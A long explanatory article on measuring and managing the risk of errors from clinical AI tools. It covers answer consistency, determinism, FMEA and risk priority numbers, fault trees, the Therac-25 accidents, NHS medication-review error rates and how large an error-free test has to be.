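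ChatGPT-5.5 was consistent on 94.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 89.3% and Grok 4.1 on 84.7%. Outright contradictions were rare, with one pair for ChatGPT, three for Gemini and five for Grok. The questions were written from a patient's point of view, and a third described emergencies by design, so the percentages don't apply directly to tools for clinicians. Xiao and colleagues used the public websites, where a vendor can change a model without notice, and they did not attribute the differences to random sampling alone.

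Treatment decisions for cancer varied more. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, tested four models, all since superseded, on 107 cases of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer that specialists at a South Korean hospital had discussed at their treatment conference. The models had to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation therapy, active surveillance and further evaluation. The team submitted each case four times in separate sessions. The later answers differed from the first in 12.8% of repeats for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for GPT-4o.

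Each answer was one of five options, so rewording alone could not count as a change. Some changes may still be smaller than they look, because the team classified each plan by its first step. A switch from "surgery" to "chemotherapy" might mean chemotherapy before an operation rather than instead of one. The causes of the changes remain unknown because the models' public websites do not show their settings. With GPT-5.2, the website chose between a faster and a slower variant for each question without showing which it used.

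Using the first answer as the baseline also distorts the figures. If a model answers surgery once and then chemotherapy three times, all three repeats differ from the first answer. If the surgery answer had come last, only one of the three would differ, although the model had given the same four answers. Comparing all six pairs of answers avoids this problem, since half of them agree in either order. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (74.0% agreement) was about as stable as GPT-5.2 (74.5%).

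Apparent accuracy also depended on which answer was scored. Claude Sonnet 4.5's first answer matched the specialists' decision in 48.6% of cases, but its most frequent answer matched in 66.3% of the cases that had one. A clinician who asks once may not get the most frequent answer.

A steady average score can hide errors that move from question to question. *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam* reports that GPT-3.5 took the same 335-question exam five times and scored between 60% and 62% each time, yet 21% to 33% of its answers changed from one attempt to the next. A hospital that tests a tool twice and measures the same accuracy has not shown that the same patients would get the same advice.

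The changes may also be concentrated in harder judgments. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* compared five models over two rounds. The two least stable models varied most in their answers on drug interactions and on drugs that did not match the diagnosis. Their answers were consistent on rule-like mistakes, such as the wrong route of administration.

Two answers to the same request may recommend the same drug while only one mentions a warning. Such an omission is more than a change in wording, but it leaves the recommendation the same. In *Challenges of Auditing*, repeated answers through the same mode of access had only about 62% to 66% of their additional clinical concepts in common. AI agents can place orders themselves, so the exact contents of those orders also matter. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) points out that an earlier study reran each task three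 times but compared only whether the agent had succeeded, not the orders themselves.

Doctors' advice also varies. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), physicians' ratings varied more than the models' in all four scenarios, with median standard deviations of 0.77 to 1.39 compared with 0.40 to 0.55. Some variation in advice is therefore normal in medicine, and a difference between two answers is an error only when at least one of them is wrong for the patient.

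### Would determinism solve the problem?

A deterministic tool would remove this variation by always giving the same output for the same inputs and configuration. A test result for an input would still hold when the tool was in use, and two clinicians who submitted the same request would get the same advice. If an answer changed after an update, the update would be the cause. Suzuki showed that such a system is possible. The company's system made 776 assessments of glucose meters and reproduced every one byte for byte after restarts, on other days, under different loads and on a second machine with the same type of GPU.

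The remedy depends first on keeping the configuration fixed. When Suzuki moved the same software to a different type of GPU, 34 of the 776 labels changed, including 30 of the 650 for which the model received exactly the same prompt. Changing one setting for how the software divides up long prompts altered six to eight labels when the server handled several requests at once. A hospital that wants deterministic output would therefore have to run an open-weight model itself and keep the same type of hardware for as long as it needed to reproduce old results. None of the 14 commercial deployments offered the hospital this option.

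Determinism helps only if the same input comes back, which is rare in medicine. A deterministic model gives the same output for the same characters, but if one doctor writes "short of breath" and another writes "SOB", they could get different answers. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured the share of distinct outputs from two older models at temperature zero. For GPT-4o mini, the share was 24% on exact repeats and 57% after small changes such as synonyms. For a small Llama model, it rose from 9% to 27%. These figures count only differences in wording, but small changes can also affect correctness. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites work in which the performance of clinical models varied by 8% to 50% with phrasing and by 5% to 18% with the order of the information.

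A repeatable answer can still be unsafe. A deterministic tool that gives the wrong dose for a patient will give the same dose every time the request is repeated. Xiao and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, which counts two unsafe answers as consistent if they agree. Asking again would no longer help a clinician who doubted the dose, and the clinician might even take the repeated answer as confirmation. Some methods also treat disagreement among several answers as a warning, but a deterministic tool would produce such disagreement only if its inputs or settings were deliberately varied.

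Determinism can even increase the number of errors. The anticoagulant tool in the earlier example makes 40 dangerous suggestions a year. Suppose that they come from two groups of requests. In 100 requests the dangerous dose has a 10% chance of appearing, and in 50 others it has a 60% chance:

100 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.6 = 40.

If the tool always gave its most probable dose, the first group would produce no dangerous suggestions and the second would produce 50, raising the yearly total from 40 to 50. If all 40 had instead come from 400 requests, each with a 10% chance of a dangerous suggestion, the total would fall to zero. The effect depends on how often the dangerous dose is also the most probable one, which a hospital can learn only by testing.

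The 50 remaining errors would at least be easier to work on. A reviewer who found one could reproduce it from the saved request, try a correction, and see whether the dose changed.

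## Failure-mode analysis when nothing has broken

A common version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from TG-100, a 2016 report by the American radiotherapy task group on hazard analysis. This version assumes that people who know the process can name and rate its failures. Both are harder when a tool runs exactly as built and still gives a wrong answer.

### From a process map to a priority number

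The team first maps the process, which for the warfarin tool runs from the record to the patient. The level of detail matters because the team will not list failures in any step missing from the map.

For each step, the team writes down every failure mode it can think of, along with the causes and the effect on the patient. At the input step, the tool might use an old INR. One cause would be the laboratory's change of code, and the effect would be an overdose. The team then rates each entry from 1 to 10 for occurrence (O), severity (S) and detectability (D). A high D means that the failure is hard to detect. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number:

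RPN = O × S × D.

Severity runs from 1 for no effect to 10 for a catastrophe. The other two ratings stand for percentages, which Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026), in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, reproduce from TG-100:

| Rating | O: how often the failure occurs | D: share of failures that go undetected |
|---|---|---|
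| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | under 0.2% | 2% |
| 6 | under 0.5% | 5% |
| 7 | under 1% | 10% |
| 8 | under 2% | 15% |
| 9 | under 5% | 20% |
| 10 | over 5% | over 20% |

The team first rates each failure as if no checks were in place, so that trust in existing checks does not bias the ratings. Suppose it gives the outdated INR an O of 3, an S of 8 and a D of 9, for an RPN of 216. It then looks for a countermeasure, such as a daily comparison of the tool's inputs with the laboratory system, and rates the failure again. If D falls to 2, the RPN falls to 48. The team repeats this until it considers the remaining RPNs acceptable.

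### A published example from medical imaging

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, worked through these steps for a simplified imaging clinic. A scanner produces images, an AI tool marks possible tumours, and physicians interpret the result and decide on treatment. For the tool itself, the main failure mode is a faulty prediction, with three causes:

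| Cause of the faulty prediction | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

Hardware rarely fails, and staff notice when it does. Improper input, such as a scan outside the range the model was made for, should produce output that looks wrong. But a non-robust model may fail to mark a tumour on an ordinary scan, and the patient may then get the wrong treatment without anyone noticing. Mercolli and colleagues kept the occurrence score for this failure at 3 because they assumed that nobody attacks the tool and that the inputs are of the expected kind.

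The broken computer has the lowest RPN in the analysis, and the intact but unreliable model has the highest. FMEA can therefore represent a silent error by giving it a high D. The difficulty is finding a basis for the ratings. An O of 3 means one failure in 2,000 cases, but nobody measured that rate. In the Kenyan clinics described earlier, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of consultations. The task was different, but a similar rate here would give an O of 10 and raise the RPN from 240 to 800.

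Ratings can also hide contradictions. The ratings in this example, which is only an illustration, look plausible until someone converts them back into percentages. The three causes of a faulty prediction add up to about 0.08%. But the analysis also lists faulty AI output as a reason why physicians misinterpret the images, and there it has an occurrence rating of 6, or between 0.2% and 0.5%. Physicians would therefore be misled by faulty output several times more often than the tool produced it.

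To reduce the score of 240, Mercolli and colleagues propose better training for physicians, more time to read the images and a second signature on decisions. These measures would justify a lower D in the next round of scoring. They conclude that a clinic can safely use even an unreliable AI tool if the steps around it are strong enough. This is true if physicians catch the errors, but entering a lower D doesn't show that they do. The Kenyan clinicians adopted more than half of the harmful recommendations, at least in part.

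The definition of D is not settled. In the table from Emert and colleagues, a failure gets a 10 if more than 20% of cases go undetected. Mercolli and colleagues give a 10 to failures that staff detect in at most 20% of cases, so at least 80% go undetected. An error that clinicians miss half the time would get a 10 under Emert's definition and a lower score under Mercolli's.

### What to list when the model runs as built

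"Faulty prediction" is too broad to rate as one failure mode, because it covers both a missed tumour and a slightly misplaced outline, which can't sensibly share a severity rating. A team therefore has to divide wrong outputs into smaller groups, whether by what is wrong with the output, why it went wrong, or which patients it affects.

Grouping errors by output lets a reviewer classify an error without knowing its cause. *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, treats omissions and hallucinations (content that the source does not support) as the two central types. *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* sorts errors first by whether they arise at the input or the output stage, and then by type. Finer groups can reveal weak points. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026),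 researchers substituted terms in radiology reports and checked whether the summaries reflected the changes. GPT-5-mini failed on 23.7% of anatomical terms and 8.1% of disease terms. It failed in 24 of 46 cases for the word "suspicious", which can distinguish a possible cancer from a harmless spot.

A list of causes is more useful to whoever has to repair the tool, but the same cause can produce many different outputs, and people often can't agree on the cause of a learned model's failure. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) separates "failure reasons", which explain why the system went wrong, from "failure modes", which describe what a reader would see. It reports 178 failures in the cases of 148 patients. A clinician rated the likely harm of each, from none to death, if someone followed the recommendation without further review.

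Neither grouping shows who is at risk. In the anticoagulant example, the overall rate of 1 in 500 gives an O of 6, but the rate of 1 in 25 among kidney patients gives an O of 9. With an S of 8 and a D of 10, the RPN is 480 for the tool as a whole and 720 for its use in kidney patients. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar entry for a radiotherapy planning tool, with an RPN of 105 for biased output for specific ethnic groups.

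One worksheet can hold all three groupings. Output types make the best rows because reviewers can count them. The suspected cause can go in a separate column, where a wrong guess doesn't change the count. Patient groups work best as a breakdown of each rate, with a separate row only for groups whose rate is clearly higher.

### A framework for discharge summaries

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, April 2026) presents a version of FMEA for clinical text written by a language model. A panel of eight experts from several disciplines collected failure modes from the literature and brainstorming, settled on 14, and grouped them into categories. This version uses five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability instead of the ten-point scales in FMEA.

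The team tested the framework on 36 discharge summaries that an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, wrote from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers annotated the summaries independently in two rounds. Their agreement improved between rounds and reached "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying failure modes and "good" for rating severity and detectability. They gave the framework a usability score of 79.2 out of 100.

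That is encouraging, given how little the annotators of the staged hospital cases agreed about harm. The results of Bednarczyk and colleagues suggest that a shared list and some practice may help annotators agree, although the two tasks were too different to compare directly.

However, with only four patients, the test could easily miss errors that occur only in, for example, pregnancy or dialysis. It averaged nine summaries per patient, so it could show how much the model's errors vary for the same patient. The detectability ratings have a weakness that adding patients would not fix. Reviewers rate how hard an error is to detect after finding it in a deliberate search, whereas a family doctor reading the summary between two appointments may not be looking for errors. Errors that every reviewer missed are the hardest to detect, but they get no rating.

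### AI-FMEA

Pan and colleagues propose AI-FMEA, a broader scheme for AI systems of any kind. They place failures at four levels. A technical component can fail, as when a model makes a wrong prediction. The system's working loop can fail, for example by skipping a validation step or relying on outdated memory. An AI agent can act outside its authority, and agents in a network can lose information when they hand work to one another. A tool that only suggests warfarin doses will mostly fail at the component level, but one that can also order blood tests could fail at the other levels too.

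Their table lists 12 failure modes, with typical causes, detection signals and controls for each, but no numerical ratings. The signals are the most useful part for silent errors because a hospital could monitor each one. Drift is a gradual change in the patients or in how their data relate to outcomes. One signal of it is a rising error rate on sentinel cases, a fixed set that staff can resubmit regularly. One signal of unsound reasoning is contradiction between repeated runs.

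AI-FMEA also includes some failures that checking the final answer would miss. Pan and colleagues call it a reasoning failure if the tool invents a laboratory value and then suggests the right dose. They count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks the information it needs and refers the case to a person.

The list mixes causes, such as drift in the data, with errors a reader can see, such as hallucinations, though. If a model starts inventing values after the hospital opens a new ward, one team could record this as drift and another as hallucination. Pan and colleagues illustrate their wider programme with self-driving cars, a laboratory test of a classifier and a simulation, so it is unclear how consistently hospital staff would fill in the table.

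### Multiplying ratings

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) object to the RPN on mathematical grounds. Its ratings are ordinal, so they show order but not how far apart two ratings are. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by another rating produces a number with no clear meaning.

Because the RPN is the product of three ratings from 1 to 10, only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and 24 different combinations of ratings give exactly 120. A one-point disagreement about severity can also change the RPN by very different amounts, even for two failures that both start at 192. If occurrence and detection are both rated 8, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points. If occurrence is rated 3 and detection 8, raising severity from 8 to 9 adds only 24.

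The percentages behind the ratings show how this can mislead a team about silent errors. Take two failures with a severity of 8:

- Failure A has an O of 3 and a D of 3, so its RPN is 72. It occurs in 0.05% of cases and 0.5% of those go undetected, which makes 2.5 undetected failures per million cases.
- Failure B has an O of 1 and a D of 8, so its RPN is 64. It occurs in 0.01% of cases and 15% of those go undetected, which makes 15 per million.

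The team would deal with A first, although B gets past the checks six times as often.

The scale for D also reaches its maximum of 10 at a low miss rate. Suppose that clinicians miss 90% of a tool's dangerous suggestions, and a new check cuts this to 25%. The number of undetected errors falls by 72%, but D stays at 10, so the RPN doesn't change.

Emert and colleagues accept the mathematical objection to the risk priority number (RPN) but defend a narrower use of it. They rated 44 failure modes in proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy, first with no check of the individual patient's treatment plan and then with each of three kinds of check. The total RPN fell by 40.3% with checks based on the machine's log files, by 34.7% with measurements, and by 8.5% with a second dose calculation. They think the RPN can show which check helps more, provided the same scale is used throughout and nobody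 relies on the rank of a single failure, but they do not treat these figures as reductions in clinical risk.

This defence is reasonable for a broad comparison within one clinic, but it is less helpful for AI tools. A hospital using them usually needs to know about a few specific errors, and the ceiling on D can hide the improvement the hospital is looking for. The US Veterans Administration's version, Healthcare FMEA, uses four-point scales and considers detectability only after a decision tree has shown that a failure needs action. Shebl and colleagues did not test it but expected it to share at least some of these problems.

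### Two teams with two lists

The ratings matter less if the list of failures is unreliable. In 2009, teams at two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust carried out separate FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the process into similar steps and each identified 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many failures neither team found. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50, or 34%. If it also found 34% of all possible failures, its list of 50 implies a total of about 147. Together the teams listed 83, which would leave about 64 that neither found. The true number would be higher if some failures are easier for both teams to find than others, and lower if the teams sometimes described the same failure in different words.

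Shebl and colleagues compared the lists with incidents that staff had reported over three years. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. A team that maps a process thinks about what people do at each step and can easily forget that they may do nothing. This gap is worrying for AI advice because most of its severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions.

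The teams' ratings did not match the reports either. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. It is unclear which estimate was more accurate. Shebl and colleagues cite studies in which reporting systems captured about 6% of adverse events and 1% of prescribing errors, so the mismatch may be due to underreporting rather than overestimates by the teams.

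Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, question whether the evidence for FMEA justifies its wide use in healthcare. They still see value in bringing doctors, nurses and pharmacists together to map a process. They advise teams to draw on audits and incident reports as well as memory, and to treat the scores as at most a guide to discussion. They also warn that a team can become so focused on lowering its risk priority numbers that it loses sight of the patients.

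### What the experts left out

More thorough teams also miss failure modes. The Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool from MD Anderson Cancer Center, automatically outlines organs on a scan and plans radiotherapy. Experts had analysed it twice, and the larger analysis listed 290 failure modes. Nair and colleagues then had staff who knew the tool well prompt four language models for more failure modes.

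The models proposed 190 failure modes. The team discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that neither earlier analysis had included. Most were minor. The experts gave the 79 an average risk priority number of 36, and only three exceeded 125, a threshold from the previous study. In the highest-scoring one, at 360, users skip their own quality checks because they believe the software has already done them. In another, each person assumes that a colleague is checking, and in the other, nobody has the job of checking the outlines. All three can happen without any software malfunction.

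Two groups of clinical users in South Africa found several of the new failures plausible, but most had never happened in their clinics. The 79 are therefore possibilities to watch for, and it is unknown how many will occur.

The language models were much less useful for rating. Their average RPN was 110, three times the experts' figure, partly because the team kept the higher score whenever duplicates differed. They also ranked the failures differently from the experts, with a concordance index (the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order) of 0.53. Two unrelated rankings would score about 0.5, though Nair and colleagues call the result modest agreement.

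If two expert analyses can miss 79 failure modes in a tool with a fairly fixed task, no team will produce a full list for a language model that writes free text. A hospital can allow for this by adding a row for "any other dangerous output" and estimating its rate from a random sample. Reviewers then have to recognise dangerous outputs, which is easier than predicting them.

### Measured rates instead of guessed ratings

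Such a sample can replace the guessed ratings for the other rows too. Reviewers judge a random sample of outputs and report the number wrong and the sample size. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automated grader marked 78 of a model's 1,664 answers about patients as incorrect. That is 4.7%, with a 95% interval of about 3.8% to 5.8%, or wider if many answers concern the same patients. This percentage is more informative than a rating on the TG-100 scale, which could be 9 or 10 here.

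The researchers also asked each question in two equivalent wordings. In 38 pairs, one answer was right and the other wrong. A hospital that tests each question only once will miss such inconsistencies, so it should repeat at least part of its sample with both identical and reworded requests.

Error rates should be reported with their denominators. *CARE* cites published hallucination rates that range from 1–2% to 42%, and omission rates from 3–4% to 47%. The low figures come from controlled tests by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. The 42% is the share of summaries with at least one hallucination. Rates with different denominators can look further apart than they are. If 2% of a model's sentences contain a hallucination, and the errors are independent, about 40% of its 25-sentence notes will contain at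 least one.

Measurement still requires judgment. When two radiologists assessed the factual accuracy of the same radiology summaries, their agreement score was only 0.54, where 1 is perfect. A hospital should have at least two people judge part of the sample and report how often they disagree.

For the anticoagulant tool, suppose that reviewers examine 2,000 of the year's 20,000 suggestions and find six dangerous ones. In this invented example, the worksheet might look like this:

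| Failure mode | Found in 2,000 | Expected per year (95% interval) | Who would notice, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose too high | 3 | 30 (6 to 88) | Clinic, at the next blood test |
| Dose too low | 1 | 10 (0 to 56) | Clinic, at the next blood test |
| Necessary warning missing | 2 | 20 (2 to 72) | Pharmacist, the same day, if the other drug is on file |
| Any other dangerous output | 0 | 0 (0 to 37) | Unknown |

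The intervals overlap too much to show which failure is the most common. Guessed ratings would have given a definite order, but from less information. The estimated total is more certain, at 60 a year with an interval of 22 to 130, which includes the true figure of 40. Estimating rarer errors would require a much larger sample.

These rates can also replace the RPN. The three factors in the earlier estimate of yearly harm (dangerous suggestions, the share approved and the share of those that end in harm) correspond to occurrence, detectability and severity. Unlike an RPN, their product is a number of patients per year, which means the same in every hospital. Pan and colleagues recommend a similar measure, the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They caution that most failures may be harmless and a few catastrophic, so it is better to calculate deaths and minor injuries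 separately than to rely on an average.

### Adding the time to detection

The last column of the worksheet records how long a failure would take to detect, which the D rating leaves out. D is the chance that a failure goes undetected, but Emert and colleagues note that teams disagree about what it means to detect an error "in time". A warfarin overdose will probably show up in the next blood test, so a team could give it a low D whether that test is due in a week or a month.

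Earlier detection can greatly reduce harm, even if the tool makes the same mistakes and clinicians approve just as many of them. Suppose clinicians approve half of the 30 excessive doses, so 15 patients a year start taking too much warfarin. Each has a 0.1% chance of a serious bleed per day until a blood test reveals the problem and the clinic corrects the dose. With a test after 30 days, each patient's risk is about 3%, and the clinic can expect roughly one bleed every two years. With a test after seven days, the risk is 0.7%, or about one bleed every ten years.

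For a fault that persists, the delay in detecting it also determines how many patients it reaches. If a changed laboratory code causes five wrong suggestions a day, a daily comparison of the two systems limits the total to about five, while a monthly audit could allow 150. The worksheet should therefore state, for each failure mode, how long the error is likely to go unnoticed and how soon it could hurt someone. If harm could come first, even a reliable check will be too late for some patients.

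## Fault trees and the probability of an error

An FMEA worksheet lists failures one at a time, whereas a fault tree can show which of them must happen together before a dangerous dose reaches a patient, and how often that combination will occur. This requires someone to supply a probability for every event at the bottom of the tree.

### A tree for the anticoagulant tool

The anticoagulant tool makes 20,000 suggestions a year, 40 of them dangerous. Suppose that in 10 of the 40 the tool worked from wrong or outdated inputs, such as an old INR, and that in the other 30 the inputs were correct and the model still proposed a dangerous dose. Suppose also that clinicians catch 80% of dangerous suggestions. The event to prevent goes at the top:

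- A patient takes a dangerous dose that the tool suggested (AND)
  - The tool suggests a dangerous dose (OR)
    - A: wrong inputs lead to a dangerous dose (probability 0.0005 per suggestion)
    - B: the model gives a dangerous dose for correct inputs (0.0015)
  - C: the clinician approves the dose (0.2)

The three lettered items are basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) sets out the usual formal definition, in which each basic event has the value 1 if it has occurred and 0 if it has not, and a "structure function" turns these values into a 1 or 0 for the top event. If the events are independent and each appears only once, the same function works with probabilities. An AND gate multiplies them:

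*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

An OR gate multiplies the chances that nothing happens and subtracts the result from 1:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

The OR gate gives a probability of 1 − 0.9995 × 0.9985, or about 0.002, that a suggestion is dangerous. The AND gate multiplies this by 0.2, the probability that the clinician misses it, to give 0.0004, or about 8 missed dangerous suggestions in a year with 20,000 suggestions. This multiplication is valid only if clinicians catch 80% of the tool's dangerous suggestions in particular, and they may well catch a smaller share of those than of errors in general.

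A larger tree is easier to read through its minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one of them would prevent it. This tree has two, {A, C} and {B, C}. The probability of a cut set is the product of its events, and for rare events the top probability is close to the sum over all the minimal cut sets:

0.0005 × 0.2 + 0.0015 × 0.2 = 0.0001 + 0.0003 = 0.0004.

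The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases in which all three events occur. Cut sets also prevent a more serious mistake, which is multiplying probabilities gate by gate when the same event appears under both inputs of an AND gate. If that event has a probability of 0.2, multiplying gives 0.04, but the correct answer is 0.2 because the event has to happen only once.

Event C is in both cut sets, so halving the share of dangerous doses that clinicians approve would reduce the yearly total from 8 to 4. Halving the errors due to wrong inputs would reduce it only to 7. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) contains a similar tree, without probabilities, for an imaging clinic. An AND gate in that tree joins a faulty AI output with the physicians' failure to recognise it, so the physicians' check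 is the only step that can stop an AI error from reaching the patient.

Missing warnings need their own branch in the fault tree. If the tool fails to mention that a new antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin, the clinician has nothing to approve or reject, so the 80% does not apply.

The figure of 8 is also less certain than it looks. The hospital's reviewers found six dangerous suggestions in a sample of 2,000 and estimated 60 a year, with an interval of 22 to 130. Even if the 80% is exactly right, the tree gives 12 a year from those numbers, with an interval of about 4 to 26.

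### Therac-25: the events that the tree left out

A fault tree contains only the events its analysts decide to include. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

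AECL drew up a fault tree in March 1983. It included computer failures caused by broken hardware or random electronic errors, but excluded any remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to selecting the wrong mode, but its report did not justify either number.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain, along with a dose reading far below the prescription. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the accident.

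Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received an overdose and died of it three weeks later. This time the hospital's physicist worked with her to repeat exactly what she had done. They eventually found that the error appeared only when someone edited the entry quickly. An AECL engineer who tried the next day could not reproduce the error until the physicist told him about the speed.

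The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator changed the mode during that time, one part of the software could act on the new entry while another kept the old one. The error had a definite cause, and it seemed non-reproducible only because the engineers did not know which condition to repeat. With a vendor's language model, an error may depend on how busy the server was at that moment, and a hospital cannot recreate that load even if it knows that the load was the cause.

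The older Therac-20 had the same bug, but it harmed nobody because separate protective circuits kept the beam off. A physicist in Chicago noticed only that fuses blew whenever a new class of students used the machine. An overdose on the Therac-20 required both a software error and a failure of the protective circuits, which a fault tree represents as an AND gate. AECL relied on software for these protective functions in the Therac-25, which in effect removed the AND gate.

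Unsupported numbers also made the overdoses harder to recognise. After an accident in Ontario in 1985, AECL modified the machines and told users that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed stripes of reddened skin that December, hospital staff did not suspect an overdose. Their physicist later cited AECL's claim as the reason.

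After the accidents, AECL analysed the machine again. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* recounts that the company now included software in its fault trees but gave every software event the same rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is hard to defend, because different software functions need not fail equally often. The trees still showed which failures could cause an overdose alone and which only in combination. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The inspection could not give high confidence in two functions, electron scanning and energy selection. That was enough for AECL to add computer-independent interlocks for both, without knowing how often the software would fail.

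### What the probability describes

An analyst who includes software errors in a fault tree has to say what their probability means. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the start, and for any input a program is either right or wrong. Only the input varies, so the "failure probability" of a conventional program is the share of its inputs that it gets wrong. A language model's output can also vary between runs on the same input, which adds a second source of chance.

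For the anticoagulant tool, the probability in the tree is an average over the hospital's patients. If *w* is the share of patients in a group and *p* is the error rate in that group, then

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

In the earlier case where only kidney patients are at risk, this gives 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. The second hospital has twice the proportion of kidney patients, so the tree gives 16 dangerous doses a year instead of 8.

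Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that when people speak of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody could measure how demanding an environment was. The weighted average only partly solves this problem. It works if the hospital knows which patient groups matter and if the error rate within each group is the same across hospitals.

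### Measured rates from NHS patients

Error rates from real patients are still rare. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, published in December 2025, reports some and grades the harm the errors could have done. The researchers gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, coded patient records from Cheshire and Merseyside in England. The model had to decide whether each patient's medication needed changing, identify the problems and propose what to do. An experienced clinician then judged its answers for 277 patients.

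The model flagged all 206 patients who the clinician judged had a problem, and 12 of the 71 who the clinician judged did not. But its whole answer was correct for only 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9% (95% interval 41.1% to 52.8%). The probability to enter in a fault tree could therefore be zero if the event is a missed patient, 17% if it is a false alarm, or 53% if it is any mistake in the answer.

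The researchers had deliberately chosen many complicated patients. When they reweighted the results to match the general population, the false-alarm rate fell from 16.9% to 7.7%. A composite score for answer quality, with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.83 for patients on four or fewer medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

Only 25 of the 178 failures were factual errors. More often, the model applied a correct rule wrongly to the patient's situation. One patient had prescriptions for both 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, because no single tablet contains the intended 3.75 mg. The model treated the second prescription as a duplicate and recommended stopping it. Better drug data would prevent few failures of this kind.

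The clinician graded the likely result as no harm in 48.3% of failures, mild harm in 43.5% and moderate harm in 7.5%. One failure was potentially severe and none was likely to be fatal. The potentially severe failure involved a 76-year-old woman with heart failure who took warfarin for an irregular heartbeat. The model recommended immediately stopping another of her drugs, verapamil. Verapamil is risky in heart failure, but the recommendation did not account for the possibility that she might need it to control her heart rate.

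Grades like these can help a hospital estimate *h*, the share of approved errors that end in harm. But they are one person's judgment of events that never happened. The researchers also note that reviews of long-term medication may present fewer chances for disaster than emergency prescribing.

The error rates are probably too low as well, because the clinician saw the model's answer before judging the case. The researchers ran the model ten times per patient to measure its consistency. When it had initially flagged a patient, it did so again in 96.4% of later runs, but when it had not, it left the patient unflagged in only 62.9%. They calculated that this inconsistency should have limited the model's accuracy to about 87.8%. Yet the clinician agreed with it in 95.7% of cases, presumably in part because of having seen its answer first.

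### What a test without errors can establish

Suppose that the supplier of the anticoagulant tool improves it and claims fewer than one dangerous suggestion in 10,000, or two a year instead of 40. The hospital tests *n* cases and finds no dangerous suggestion. Butler and Finelli give the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of a test with no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, the hospital needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

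*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

For *p* = 1/10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 cases, or about 30,000. If one of them produces a dangerous suggestion, the hospital can rule out only rates above about 1 in 6,300.

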